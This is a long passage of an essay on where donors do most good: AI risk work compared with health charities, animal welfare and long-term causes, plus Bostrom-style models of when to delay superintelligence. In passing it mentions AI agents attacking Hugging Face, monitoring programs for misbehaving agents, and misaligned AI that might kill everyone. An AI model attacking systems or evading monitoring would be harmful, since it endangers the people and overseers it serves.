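American agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost several million dollars for each life they save, so the spending would meet the government's usual standard without any appeal to the far future. It would not meet a global donor's standard, because even if the measures protected all 8.2 billion people equally, each life saved would cost about $49,000, nearly ten times as much as at the charity. Thornley and Shulman's argument is a good reason for governments to spend more, but a donor needs opportunities that cost less per life than the average project on their list.

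### How much risk a billion dollars removes

The cost of those opportunities depends on the size of the risk. The table shows what share of that risk $1 billion would have to remove to match the $5,000 charity.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.024%, or 1 part in 4,100 |
| 1% | 0.24%, or 1 part in 410 |
| 0.1% | 2.4%, or 1 part in 41 |
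| 0.01% | 24%, or about a quarter |
| 0.0001% | More than all of it |

The last row uses the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030. If the risk were that small, removing all of it would save 8,200 expected lives at about $122,000 each, and the money would do more good if spent on bed nets.

Nobody has measured how much spending $1 billion reduces the risk. Researchers can test whether a monitoring program catches more misbehaving agents, but they can't measure how much that lowers the chance of extinction.

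The size of the field gives some sense of how hard these reductions in risk would be to achieve. Suppose a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing. Then $1 billion pays for 2,000 years of work, a large share of what the field's estimated few thousand people do in a year. If the risk is 10%, that extra work has to remove only 1 part in 4,100 of it, which seems easy. If the risk is 0.01%, the work has to remove a quarter of it, which seems hopeless. Around 1%, whether the work can remove enough depends on how good the projects are.

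Some projects to reduce AI risk may do harm. Methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it a better product, which brings in more money to build stronger models. According to the Los Angeles Times, people left OpenAI to create Anthropic partly because of this debate. Anthropic is now one more company competing to build the most capable AI. The attack on Hugging Face began as a test of what the agents could do. Campaigns to slow AI down could also backfire if less careful developers took the lead.

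Even a moderate chance of harm matters a great deal. Suppose $1 billion has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The average effect is:

(0.6 − 0.4) ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 50,000

That is just short of the 1 in 41,000 needed to match the charity, although the project would have beaten the charity by a factor of four if it were certain to help. A donor should therefore ask anyone who wants money for AI risk work how the project might make things worse. Developing ways to detect a misbehaving agent looks safer than training a more powerful model to study it.

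### Acting on a probability nobody can measure

Some critics reject putting a probability on extinction at all. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these probabilities are vague fears expressed as numbers. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would demand evidence. People have checked the methods used to forecast elections and epidemics against many past cases, but nobody has a validated method for predicting human extinction by AI. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

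Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial guess. A donor spending her own money doesn't need to persuade voters, but she still has to decide where to give it. If she ignores extinction because nobody can measure its probability, she is in practice treating that probability as zero. Zero is also a guess, and fewer experts would defend it than would defend 1%.

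Still, poor evidence should count against a project. A donor who compares a hundred speculative projects and picks the one with the highest estimated value will often pick the one whose supporters overestimated it most. She can correct for this by giving such estimates only a little weight. Suppose an adviser claims that $1 billion would cut the risk by 1 in 1,000, and the donor thinks there is a 5% chance that he is right and otherwise expects no effect. Her own estimate is then 1 in 20,000, and AI risk work still saves about twice as many expected lives as the charity. If she thinks the chance is only 1%, her estimate falls to 1 in 100,000 and the charity saves more. The two save the same number of expected lives when the chance is about 2.4%.

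Another objection would apply even if everyone knew the probabilities exactly. If work on AI risk saves only as many expected lives per dollar as the charity, a person who gives it $5,000 has a 1 in 8.2 billion chance of saving the world. Many people think it unreasonable to give up a nearly certain benefit for such a small chance, however many lives are at stake. They could adopt a rule of ignoring any probability below, say, one in a million.

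This rule is flawed because it depends on who holds the money. Under it, 200,000 people giving $5,000 each should all ignore the risk, but a foundation with the same $1 billion can go ahead with the same projects because its chance of preventing extinction is 1 in 41,000. People already act on risks of that size. An American's chance of dying on the road in a given year is about 1 in 8,000, and wearing a seat belt removes only part of it. The rule makes more sense if all AI risk work has almost no chance of preventing extinction, but even the more sceptical experts on these panels don't seem to believe that. Asked in the 2022 tournament how to divide an extra $10,000 among the main threats to humanity, both the experts and the superforecasters gave the largest share to AI.

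Better evidence may come from smaller disasters. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, is part of a project in which AI forecasters predict a range of harms from AI, starting with the loss of a thousand lives. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Nobody can check those forecasts in time for them to be useful, but people can check forecasts of smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, for example, gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such events come much sooner or more often than forecasters expect, donors will have reason to raise their estimates of the larger risk.

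## Comparing where a donation or a career does most good

If transformative AI is only a few years away, funding anything other than AI work may look pointless, because AI might cure malaria, replace factory farms or kill everyone before a slower project achieves much. Donors wouldn't need to compare AI work with other causes in that case, because donations to those causes would do almost no good.

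### Whether AI makes other charity pointless

Researchers at Rethink Priorities examined three versions of this argument and found none of them strong enough to write off whole causes.

Even if AI aligned with human aims soon solves a problem such as malaria, preventing deaths for the five years before then is well worth doing. The researchers also doubt that a lack of intelligence holds back most causes. Good HIV drugs already exist, for instance, but political decisions in the United States cut off much of the money and staff that got them to patients. How much AI helps a cause also depends on whether the cause's opponents will have it. Nobody profits from malaria, so better technology mostly helps people fight it, but meat companies can use AI as easily as the campaigners who oppose them.

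One commenter thought this was too pessimistic about meat, because AI might design a very efficient way to make alternative proteins and investors could then build many factories at once, perhaps within a couple of years. One of the researchers agreed that construction was probably not the main obstacle but still doubted that people would want to switch. The hopeful argument is therefore fairly strong for a vaccine that doesn't exist yet, but much weaker for changes that depend on what people want.

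Work other than preventing extinction still matters even if misaligned AI might kill everyone. If the chance of extinction is 10%, a malaria programme keeps at least 90% of its expected value. At Marcus Williams's estimate of a 70% risk within three years, it would still keep at least 30%. People likewise keep vaccinating children despite the possibility of nuclear war.

The last version is that AI will change the world so much that today's plans will fail, so donors should save their money and wait. The researchers reply that AI safety work has the same problem, since a method that suits today's models may not suit the next ones. Charities that stop work also lose their experienced staff. The researchers also suggest, less convincingly, that if nobody knows whether AI will help or hinder a project, the possibilities may cancel out. But an upheaval is more likely to make a food company abandon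 a hen welfare pledge than strengthen it.

It is better to discount each project by how long its benefits take to arrive. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that AI makes a project moot, and that its benefits would otherwise arrive evenly over 3 or 20 years. The share that survives is:

over 3 years: (0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3) ÷ 3 ≈ 81%

over 20 years: (0.9 + 0.9^2 + … + 0.9^20) ÷ 20 ≈ 40%

| Yearly chance that AI makes the project moot | Value kept, benefits over 3 years | Value kept, benefits over 20 years |
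|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 74% |
| 10% | 81% | 40% |
| 30% | 51% | 12% |

Bed nets last about three years, so a 10% annual discount raises the cost of saving a life with them from $5,000 to about $6,150. A programme that trains doctors over 20 years loses far more of its value. Discounting favours quick projects over slow ones, whether or not they involve AI.

AI can also make a project more valuable. Stopping people from buying the ingredients for biological weapons is moderately useful while few people know how to make them, but it becomes much more useful if a chatbot can teach others how.

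Critics of the Rethink Priorities analysis accepted most of this but thought it missed the main argument for AI work, which is that other projects may keep nearly all their value and still be a worse use of money. The researchers replied that they had deliberately left that comparison out. The critics are right that the comparison matters more. AI risk work saves a life for about $122 on the optimistic assumptions in the last section, but for over $100,000 on the superforecasters' 2022 estimate. The gap between those figures is far larger than the rise from $5,000 to $6,150 for bed nets.

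### What companies leave for donors to do

Companies neglect people and animals who can't pay. They also spend too little on safety, because much of it is a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they have paid for it.

Suppose a safety measure costs an AI company $100 million and prevents $1 billion of harm on average, but only 5% of that harm would fall on the company. The company would save only $50 million, so it has no financial reason to pay for the measure, even though the world would gain ten times the cost. But safety is only partly a public good. Customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files, so companies already have good reason to fix failures that annoy customers.

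Bill Gates makes the market argument on behalf of the poor in the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026). The foundation published it alongside a promise to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years. Of that, 40% is for education, 40% for health care, 10% for agriculture and 10% for digital foundations such as language data, according to Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI*. Some of the education money is for American classrooms, so the poorest people won't get all of the benefit.

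Language data is one thing a donor can usefully fund. Leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English but more than 60% in Yoruba, according to the news site Observer. A company that collected Yoruba recordings might never earn back the cost, but if a donor pays for the recordings and publishes them, every developer of a health or farming app can use them. The Los Angeles Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access* (2026) reports the foundation's claim that better AI benefits one billion people, mostly English speakers, and largely leaves out the other seven billion.

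The foundation also works with three leading AI companies, as Observer describes:

- Anthropic and the foundation have a four-year, $200 million partnership in health, education and other areas, made up of grants, credits for using Claude and technical help.
- Google and the foundation have put $100 million into farming tools, which they hope will reach 200 million small farmers in Africa and South Asia.
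- OpenAI and the foundation have a $50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda.

The Google project costs 50 cents per farmer reached, which would be excellent value if even a few farmers in a hundred had noticeably better harvests. But the trials of other AI services showed that reaching farmers does not necessarily raise their incomes. A $200 million partnership may also be worth less than $200 million in cash, since credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value. The data on African languages and local crops and the tests of AI tutors may be the more valuable part, and The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* says the partners will release them publicly. A drawback of these partnerships, Observer notes, is that they give a few companies early influence over the tools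 and standards that poorer countries will use.

The Associated Press article *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* reports that the foundation is focusing more on spreading AI's benefits than on safeguards. Its $1 billion therefore goes mostly to spreading those benefits and does little to fill gaps in work to reduce AI risk.

Very little of this money is for working out how poor countries should prepare for much more capable AI. Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for research and policy work on that question, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). It said the programme was not for building new AI tools. The Gates pledge is at least 33 times as large. A donor who wants to help the poor through AI may find that policy work has less funding than chatbots.

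### How neglected each cause is in 2026

AI risk work has much more money than it did two years ago. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and helping people enter the field. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August it committed as much as in all of 2025.

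Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving in 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from roughly $570 million in 2025. The 2026 total is probably too high, because some funders give through one another and the list includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which has not published the grants it said in June it was finalising. Some commitments also cover several years. Coefficient Giving, for example, is giving over $70 million to Redwood Research over two years and $68 million to the research group Epoch AI over three. But the total leaves out what governments and AI companies themselves spend on safety.

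| Area | Money per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | Under $200 billion | All countries and all purposes |
| Gates Foundation's global health work | About $6.3 billion | 70% of a $9 billion budget |
| AI risk work | Up to about $1.85 billion | Expected giving by 13 funders in 2026 |
| Gates Foundation's AI pledge | About $500 million | At least $1 billion over two years |
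| Work against factory farming | $260–400 million | Two estimates that cover different groups |

The foreign aid figure and the higher estimate for farm animals come from 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. The lower farm animal estimate comes from Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* and covers only 211 organisations, whose spending rose about 30% from 2021 to 2024. 80,000 Hours says roughly one trillion animals die in factory farms each year, so even $400 million is only about 0.04 cents per animal, or about a quarter of a cent on the lower count given earlier. The figure for the Gates Foundation's health budget comes from the Gates Foundation (2026).

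These figures weaken the usual argument that AI risk work is neglected. A common rule of thumb is that each extra dollar does half as much good when a field's funding doubles. Funding for AI risk work has roughly tripled in a year, so by that rule an extra dollar now does about a third as much good as it did in 2025. The rule overstates the drop if good new projects have appeared as fast as the money, and Coefficient Giving says it keeps finding projects it is excited about. Even so, estimates of neglectedness from 2024 are too old for donors to rely on.

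International health aid, by contrast, fell by 21% between 2024 and 2025, to its lowest level in 15 years, according to *With Millions of Children's Lives on the Line*, a Gates Foundation release carried by Kyodo News PR Wire. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, expects its AI pledge to grow but told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that savings from AI can't make up for the billions governments have cut. Donors may be able to rescue programmes that already work but that governments have stopped paying for, which makes ordinary health charities a stronger alternative to AI work than they were before the cuts.

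AI risk work may soon receive more money. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff that donors could soon have about $370 billion of assets to give away, enough for $37–100 billion a year. Five percent of the lower figure would give AI risk work another $1.85 billion a year. Coefficient Giving argues that this is a reason to give sooner, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use such sums well.

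Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it normally gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bed nets, so that its policy grants don't depend on those companies' success. The charity could receive shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Prospective donors may want to check how much it will still need.

### The four worldviews compared

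| Worldview | What counts | Best AI benefit work | Best AI risk work | What would reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | People alive now, with proof that a programme works | Tuberculosis screening; trials of AI services | Safety methods with results that researchers can measure | A large trial in which an AI service saves lives for less than bed nets do |
| Expected value | People alive now, with long shots included | Campaigns to share AI's gains with poor countries | Work on dangers likely within ten years | Good evidence that the ten-year risk is near 0.01%, or that the work often backfires |
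| Farm animals | The suffering of farmed animals | Public data on alternative proteins; limits on crowding | Work that keeps people able to change how they treat animals | Evidence that AI will make today's welfare campaigns moot very soon |
| Long term | Everyone who might ever live | Work that makes the transition to advanced AI safer | Preventing extinction or a permanent loss of control | Evidence that another threat is cheaper to reduce |

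For a donor with the strong-evidence worldview, an established health charity still comes first, because no trial has shown that any of the AI services in the earlier sections saves a life for $5,000. This donor can reasonably fund AI benefit work as research, especially where a good trial would influence a government's spending. AI risk work comes last because nobody can show how many lives it saves. That would change if AI started causing smaller disasters often enough for researchers to measure whether a safety method prevents them.

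The expected-value worldview puts AI risk work first if the ten-year chance of extinction is 1% or more and the money goes to good projects. Its strongest competitor within AI may be political. Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 1% chance of persuading rich countries to give an extra 0.01% of their output to the poorest for one year:

$65 trillion × 0.0001 × 0.01 = $65 million

The poorest then receive $6.50 on average for each dollar the campaign spends. The 1% is only a guess, but researchers can study past aid campaigns to improve it, which they can't do for extinction. If the ten-year risk is well below 1%, this donor may do more good by funding such a campaign than by funding AI risk work.

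Farm-animal donors have a cheap alternative to any AI project. According to 80,000 Hours, campaigns against cages cost about $85 million over ten years and have already spared around 1 billion hens:

$85 million ÷ 1 billion = 8.5 cents per hen

A donor could spare about 59,000 hens from cages for the $5,000 it takes to save a child's life. Later campaigns will probably cost more per hen, since campaigners tend to approach the easiest companies first. Even so, AI work for animals has to do a lot of good per dollar to compete with cage-free campaigns. Publishing data on alternative protein ingredients might do that, because cheaper substitutes could affect billions of animals, but nobody has shown that the data would lower prices.

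The long-term worldview gives the strongest case for AI risk work. 80,000 Hours explains why by comparing two imaginary nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. For people alive today, the second is only about 1% worse, but it also prevents every later generation from existing.

If a donor counts only ten future generations as large as today's, preventing extinction is worth 11 times as much as it is for the living alone. AI risk work then matches the health charity if $1 billion cuts the risk by about 1 in 450,000, instead of the 1 in 41,000 needed when she counts only the living. But preventing extinction from AI doesn't guarantee a long future. If other threats bring a 10% risk of extinction every century, humanity would last only about ten more centuries on average.

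### Factory farming and human extinction

Human extinction would also end factory farming, so if the suffering on farms outweighs everything good in human lives, preventing extinction might seem to make things worse.

Donors who care about animals have good reasons to reject this conclusion. They can give heavy weight to a chicken's suffering and still give weight to the eight billion people who want to go on living. Many people also believe it is wrong to kill someone even if the death would prevent suffering elsewhere, so they would not count extinction as a benefit. Someone who judges outcomes only by adding up pleasure and suffering can't make this second argument.

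Even that person can't be confident that extinction would be better for animals. Wild animals also starve, fall ill and get eaten, and they would continue to if people vanished but nature survived. People are the only species likely to try to reduce that suffering. They might abolish factory farming within a century and later learn to help wild animals, or they might build many more farms. An AI that had killed everyone might also create new suffering, perhaps in digital minds.

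Advocates also need other people's trust, and a movement that welcomed human deaths would lose its supporters and its influence over how people treat animals. Most donors aren't certain of their worldview, so they should be very reluctant to accept an outcome that would be a catastrophe under almost every other worldview.

These replies show that someone with the farm-animal worldview needn't favour human extinction, but not that they should make preventing it a top priority. Other work to reduce AI risk fits that worldview better. For example, if a small group used AI to take permanent control of a country, animal advocates there might lose any chance of changing its laws.

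### Splitting money between worldviews

A donor who is unsure which worldview is right could try to average them. The trouble is that the one with the biggest numbers tends to win. Suppose she thinks there is only a 1% chance that sparing a hen from a cage matters even 1/500 as much as saving a child. At 59,000 hens per child, the hens still come out ahead:

59,000 × 0.01 ÷ 500 ≈ 1.2

She would have to give everything to hens, although she is 99% sure they matter less than that. Worldview diversification avoids this by giving each plausible worldview its own share of the money and finding the best projects within each. It also suits large funders because the best opportunities in any one area run out. Coefficient Giving says it is substantially increasing its funding for global health, farm animals and AI risk work in 2026.

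One criticism of fixed shares is that they lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose a funder gives equal amounts to hens and children, and the cost of sparing a hen then doubles to 17 cents. The $5,000 that saves a child now spares only 29,000 hens. If the funder keeps the same split, it is treating each hen as twice as valuable as before, although nothing about hens has changed. Defenders can fairly reply that the funder never claimed to know what a hen is worth compared with a child, but a funder should still review its shares when costs change this much.

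Separate budgets can also discourage people from comparing causes. Rethink Priorities estimated that 89% of the work on setting priorities at the organisations it examined compares projects within one cause, 9% compares whole causes, and 2% compares particular projects in different causes. One commenter defended the focus on single causes because a funder can choose between two hen campaigns without knowing how much hens matter. Comparing a hen campaign with a malaria charity requires an estimate of how much hens matter, and plausible estimates differ enormously.

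This defence has a weakness when applied to AI. Many funders put AI risk work in the same budget as other long-term causes. But if AI might kill people within ten years, this work also competes with malaria prevention for money meant to help people alive today. Both aim to save human lives, so a funder can compare them without deciding how to value hens or future generations.

People in effective altruism are divided. About 1,850 of them rated causes in the 2024 EA Survey. AI risks and global health ranked highest, and roughly 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority.

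| Cause | Rated it a top priority |
|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% |
| Animal welfare | 21% |
| Biosecurity | 15% |

Biosecurity had a higher average rating than animal welfare because many more people rated it near the top. When asked how to divide the movement's resources, survey respondents on average gave about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to long-term causes and 24% to helping animals in the near term. Highly engaged respondents gave more to long-term causes than less engaged ones did (38.9% compared with 29.7%).

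The survey is better evidence of what this community believes than of what does most good. People who think AI is the most important problem may be more likely to join the movement and stay in it. The survey covered AI's risks but not its benefits, so it doesn't show whether respondents would fund AI tutors or drug discovery. Respondents answered before AI agents attacked Hugging Face and before the recent cuts to health aid, and these two events might have moved their ratings in opposite directions.

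### Choosing between a job and a donation

AI risk work may now need people more than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. According to 80,000 Hours, many AI risks outside alignment and control have only tens of people working on them.

But a field can be short of people and still turn most applicants away. In October 2026, according to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles. The difference a person makes by taking a job also depends on who would otherwise take it. Suppose an AI risk project saves one expected life per $5,000, the same as the health charity, so that a researcher who costs $500,000 a year saves 100 expected lives a year. If the next-best applicant would do 90% as well, taking the job adds 10 expected lives a year. Someone who earned $100,000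 a year elsewhere and gave 10% to the health charity would save two.

The job looks better on these numbers, but if AI risk work is ten times less effective than assumed, the job adds only one life a year and the donor does more good. The calculation also leaves out what the other applicant does instead. If she would have done equally useful work elsewhere, hiring either of them takes a good researcher away from another project.

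Founders are harder to replace, because an organisation may not exist without them. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers $200,000 to more than $200 million to people starting groups that work on catastrophic risks from AI. Starting a group suits someone with experience of running an organisation better than a recent graduate.

For animal advocates, a career may also go further than a donation, since one person built most of the first AnimalHarmBench in about three months. Someone who hasn't settled on a worldview could learn a skill that is useful under several. A statistician, for example, could run a trial of a tutoring app one year and test whether a monitoring program catches misbehaving AI agents the next.

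## Judging whether slower AI development costs lives

Some AI risk work aims to slow AI down through laws, treaties or agreements between companies. Before paying for it, a donor should ask what harm a delay would do. If advanced AI would cure diseases, people will die waiting for the cures. But if it might kill everyone, releasing it before researchers know how to make it safe could lead to far more deaths.

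### Why delay looks cheap on the impersonal view

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. He had in mind a civilisation that could spread through space and last for billions of years. A delay takes a few years off the start of that future, whereas extinction removes all of it. If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of:

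1 billion years × 0.01 = 10 million years

Delaying AI by a decade would be trivial by comparison, but this calculation assumes that humanity is safe while it waits. A war or pandemic that a safe superintelligence might have prevented could wipe humanity out first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs such threats, which accumulate each year, against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. If the other threats carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, or about 10% a century, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is a much larger reduction than one part in a billion, but ordinary progress in safety research could still achieve it.

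### The 97% threshold

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom argues from the person-affecting view, which is much more favourable to speed. He answers Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence, at a rate of 170,000 people a day. He assumes that superintelligence would find ways to make old bodies young again. People would then keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, they would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007), compared with about 40 without superintelligence.

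In his simplest model, people can launch superintelligence now or never. Launching it raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

risk of extinction < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be much lower:

risk of extinction < 1 − 40 ÷ 60 ≈ 33%

It would rise again to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

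The thresholds are this high partly because the only alternative considered is never building superintelligence. A dying patient might accept an operation that kills most people who have it, but she would still wait a month if a better surgeon were about to arrive. Most people who want to slow AI down are asking for a delay of this kind, so the 97% figure is little help in judging whether they are right.

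### When another year of safety research is worth the wait

Bostrom therefore goes on to models in which safety research lowers the risk over time. A stripped-down version captures most of what happens in them. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability p, that a share m of people die of other causes each year, and that a year of safety research lowers p by an amount d. The share of people now alive who can expect to reach the long lives on offer is:

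launch now: 1 − p

launch in a year: (1 − m) × (1 − p + d)

Leaving out the tiny product of m and d, waiting is better if:

d > m × (1 − p)

Delaying the launch is worthwhile as long as the risk falls each year by more than yearly mortality times the chance that the launch succeeds. Mortality counts for less when the risk is high, because people who die during the wait lose a long life only if the launch would have succeeded.

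Bostrom sets yearly mortality at 2.5%. Suppose safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year lowers it by 5 points, while the deaths cost only 1.25 points (0.025 × 0.5), so it pays to wait. At a risk of 20%, a year of research removes 2 points and the deaths cost 2 points (0.025 × 0.8), so there is nothing more to gain. The time to get from 50% to 20% is:

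0.5 × 0.9^t = 0.2, so t ≈ 9 years

A 50% risk therefore justifies a delay of about nine years, and a 20% risk justifies none. Bostrom's full formula, which also counts the years people live while they wait and treats progress as continuous, gives 9.4 years for a 50% risk and 8 months for 20%.

The speed of research matters in a slightly odd way. If the risk starts at 50% but falls by only 1% a year, the first year removes just half a point and it is better to launch at once. If it falls by 90% a year, the work is mostly finished in under two years. The longest waits come in between. (One number in Bostrom's table appears to be a misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year it gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

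### A death rate three times too high

A yearly mortality of 2.5% would mean far more deaths than actually occur:

8.2 billion × 0.025 = 205 million deaths a year

170,000 × 365 ≈ 62 million deaths a year

The second number, from the same paper, is the actual death rate, 0.76% of the people alive each year. In an appendix, Bostrom derives 2.5% from the average person's remaining 40 years of life, since people with a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year live for 40 more years on average. He offers no other defence of the 2.5% figure and does not compare it with the actual number of deaths.

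Real death rates rise with age. Most people alive today are fairly young, and most of their deaths will come decades from now. Assuming a constant rate places many of those deaths too early. At 2.5% a year, 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years, but the true share is probably below 10%. This doesn't affect the choice between now and never, which depends only on the total years of life, but it makes a delay of a few years look about three times as deadly as it would be.

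At the actual death rate, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 7%, rather than 20%. The table shows how long that takes if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The last column uses the same rule on the impersonal view, where the harm of waiting is a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other threats.

| Risk if launched now | Wait with 2.5% mortality | Wait with actual deaths (0.76%) | Wait on the impersonal view |
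|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 years | 19 years | 37 years |
| 20% | none | 10 years | 29 years |
| 10% | none | 3 years | 22 years |
| 5% | none | none | 15 years |

The longer waits in the third column are somewhat too long, because the people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age. If their mortality had reached 1.2% a year by then, the wait from a 50% risk would be about 15 years instead of 19. Even so, for a risk of 20%, correcting the death rate changes the wait from zero to roughly a decade. The rule also shows that the person-affecting view can favour long delays, and that it disagrees most with the impersonal view when the risk is small.

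### Discounting and risk aversion

Most people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes a very long life much less valuable. In his model, discounting adds 3 points to the yearly death rate, so the two lives are worth:

without superintelligence: 1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.03) ≈ 18 years

with superintelligence: 1 ÷ (0.0007 + 0.03) ≈ 33 years

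The highest risk worth accepting when the alternative is never building superintelligence drops from 97% to 44% (1 − 18.2 ÷ 32.6). If life with superintelligence is also twice as good, it rises to 72%.

People also tend to avoid large gambles with their lives. Few would flip a coin that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom models this by raising the value of a life to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as good, so the coin flip is a bad bet. When the model includes discounting, better lives and this caution, the highest acceptable risk is about 61%.

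The table shows how each change affects the best waiting time in Bostrom's results, assuming the risk falls by a tenth each year. Each row also includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Add a 3% discount rate | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
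| Make later life twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Add risk aversion | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These refinements change the waits by only a few years. Using the real death rate would make all the waits longer, and probably matters more than any of the refinements. But the refinements matter a great deal if safety research makes no progress. If the risk stays at 50% and only years of life count, the best policy is to launch at once. A 3% discount rate changes that to never launching, and assuming that later life is twice as good changes it back. The model's answer therefore deserves little trust from anyone who thinks researchers are not learning how to make superintelligence safe, because it depends on how much they value centuries of life that nobody has experienced.

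### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom advises moving quickly until AI is capable enough and then pausing briefly before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favors this timing because he expects safety research to go fastest just after such an AI exists. Researchers could then test the system itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing what will carry over. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year, followed by a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

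The stripped-down rule shows why this leads to a short pause. His scenarios include yearly falls in risk like those in the first column.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait while the risk is above (2.5% mortality) | Wait while the risk is above (actual deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 1% |
| 25% | 9% | 3% |
| 5% | 33% | 13% |
| 2% | 56% | 28% |

Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone when it first becomes available. Four months of research at the fastest rate cut that to 13%, and a year at the next rate cuts it to 10%. After that, going ahead is better even at the actual death rate, so the pause lasts about 16 months. If the risk started at 50%, it would be 25% after those 16 months. With 2.5% mortality the pause would end then, but at the actual death rate it would continue until research was cutting the risk by less than 5% a year or the risk had fallen to 13%.

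A pause also gives researchers time to find out how dangerous the system is. Suppose they think its risk is equally likely to be 5% or 50%, and the system's chance of failing a safety test equals its true risk. Their average estimate starts at 27.5%. It falls to about 21% if the system passes and rises to 46% if it fails. Bostrom concludes that people should launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than choose a date in advance. This requires decision-makers who will act on bad results.

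The advice to hurry before a pause depends on the pause happening. A company that has raced to build superintelligence will face its strongest commercial and military pressure when it is supposed to stop. If it doesn't stop, hurrying will only have brought forward a more dangerous launch. Someone who doubts that companies or governments would pause at the end has good reason to prefer going slower from the start, even though each year of research would then achieve less.

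### When AI mainly makes people richer

Bostrom's results depend heavily on people living longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones also considers AI's effect on incomes. He imagines a planner who chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same small risk of extinction each year. According to Bostrom's summary, the best number of years depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If AI also reduces deaths, the planner should accept a much higher total risk.

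A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year (compounding continuously) and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A year of life at today's income is worth 6 units. If income is c times today's, a year might be worth:

extra income loses value slowly: 6 + ln(c)

extra income loses value quickly: 7 − 1 ÷ c

At today's income, both formulas give a year a value of 6 units, and a small pay rise adds the same amount under either. But under the second, a year can't be worth more than 7 units, even at infinite income. The planner multiplies the chance that humanity survives by the value of a year at the income it reaches, and stops when the product is highest.

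| How fast extra income loses value | Years of AI | Final income | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Quickly | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

Economists can't measure this feature of people's preferences precisely, so a government can't use the model to determine when to stop. But in the model, the case for taking large risks depends more on medicine than on wealth. If extra income loses value quickly, people should accept at most a 14% risk of extinction for infinite income (1 − 6 ÷ 7). They could accept up to a 50% risk to double the length of everyone's life, since that would double its total value (1 − 6 ÷ 12).

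An average also doesn't show how much income matters to the poor. A person who lives on $2.50 a day would value a tenfold rise in income far more than a programmer would, so growth might justify more risk for the poorer person. This holds only if the growth reaches poor people, and the forecasts discussed earlier give little reason to expect that unless the gains are deliberately shared.

### Whose consent, and whose lives

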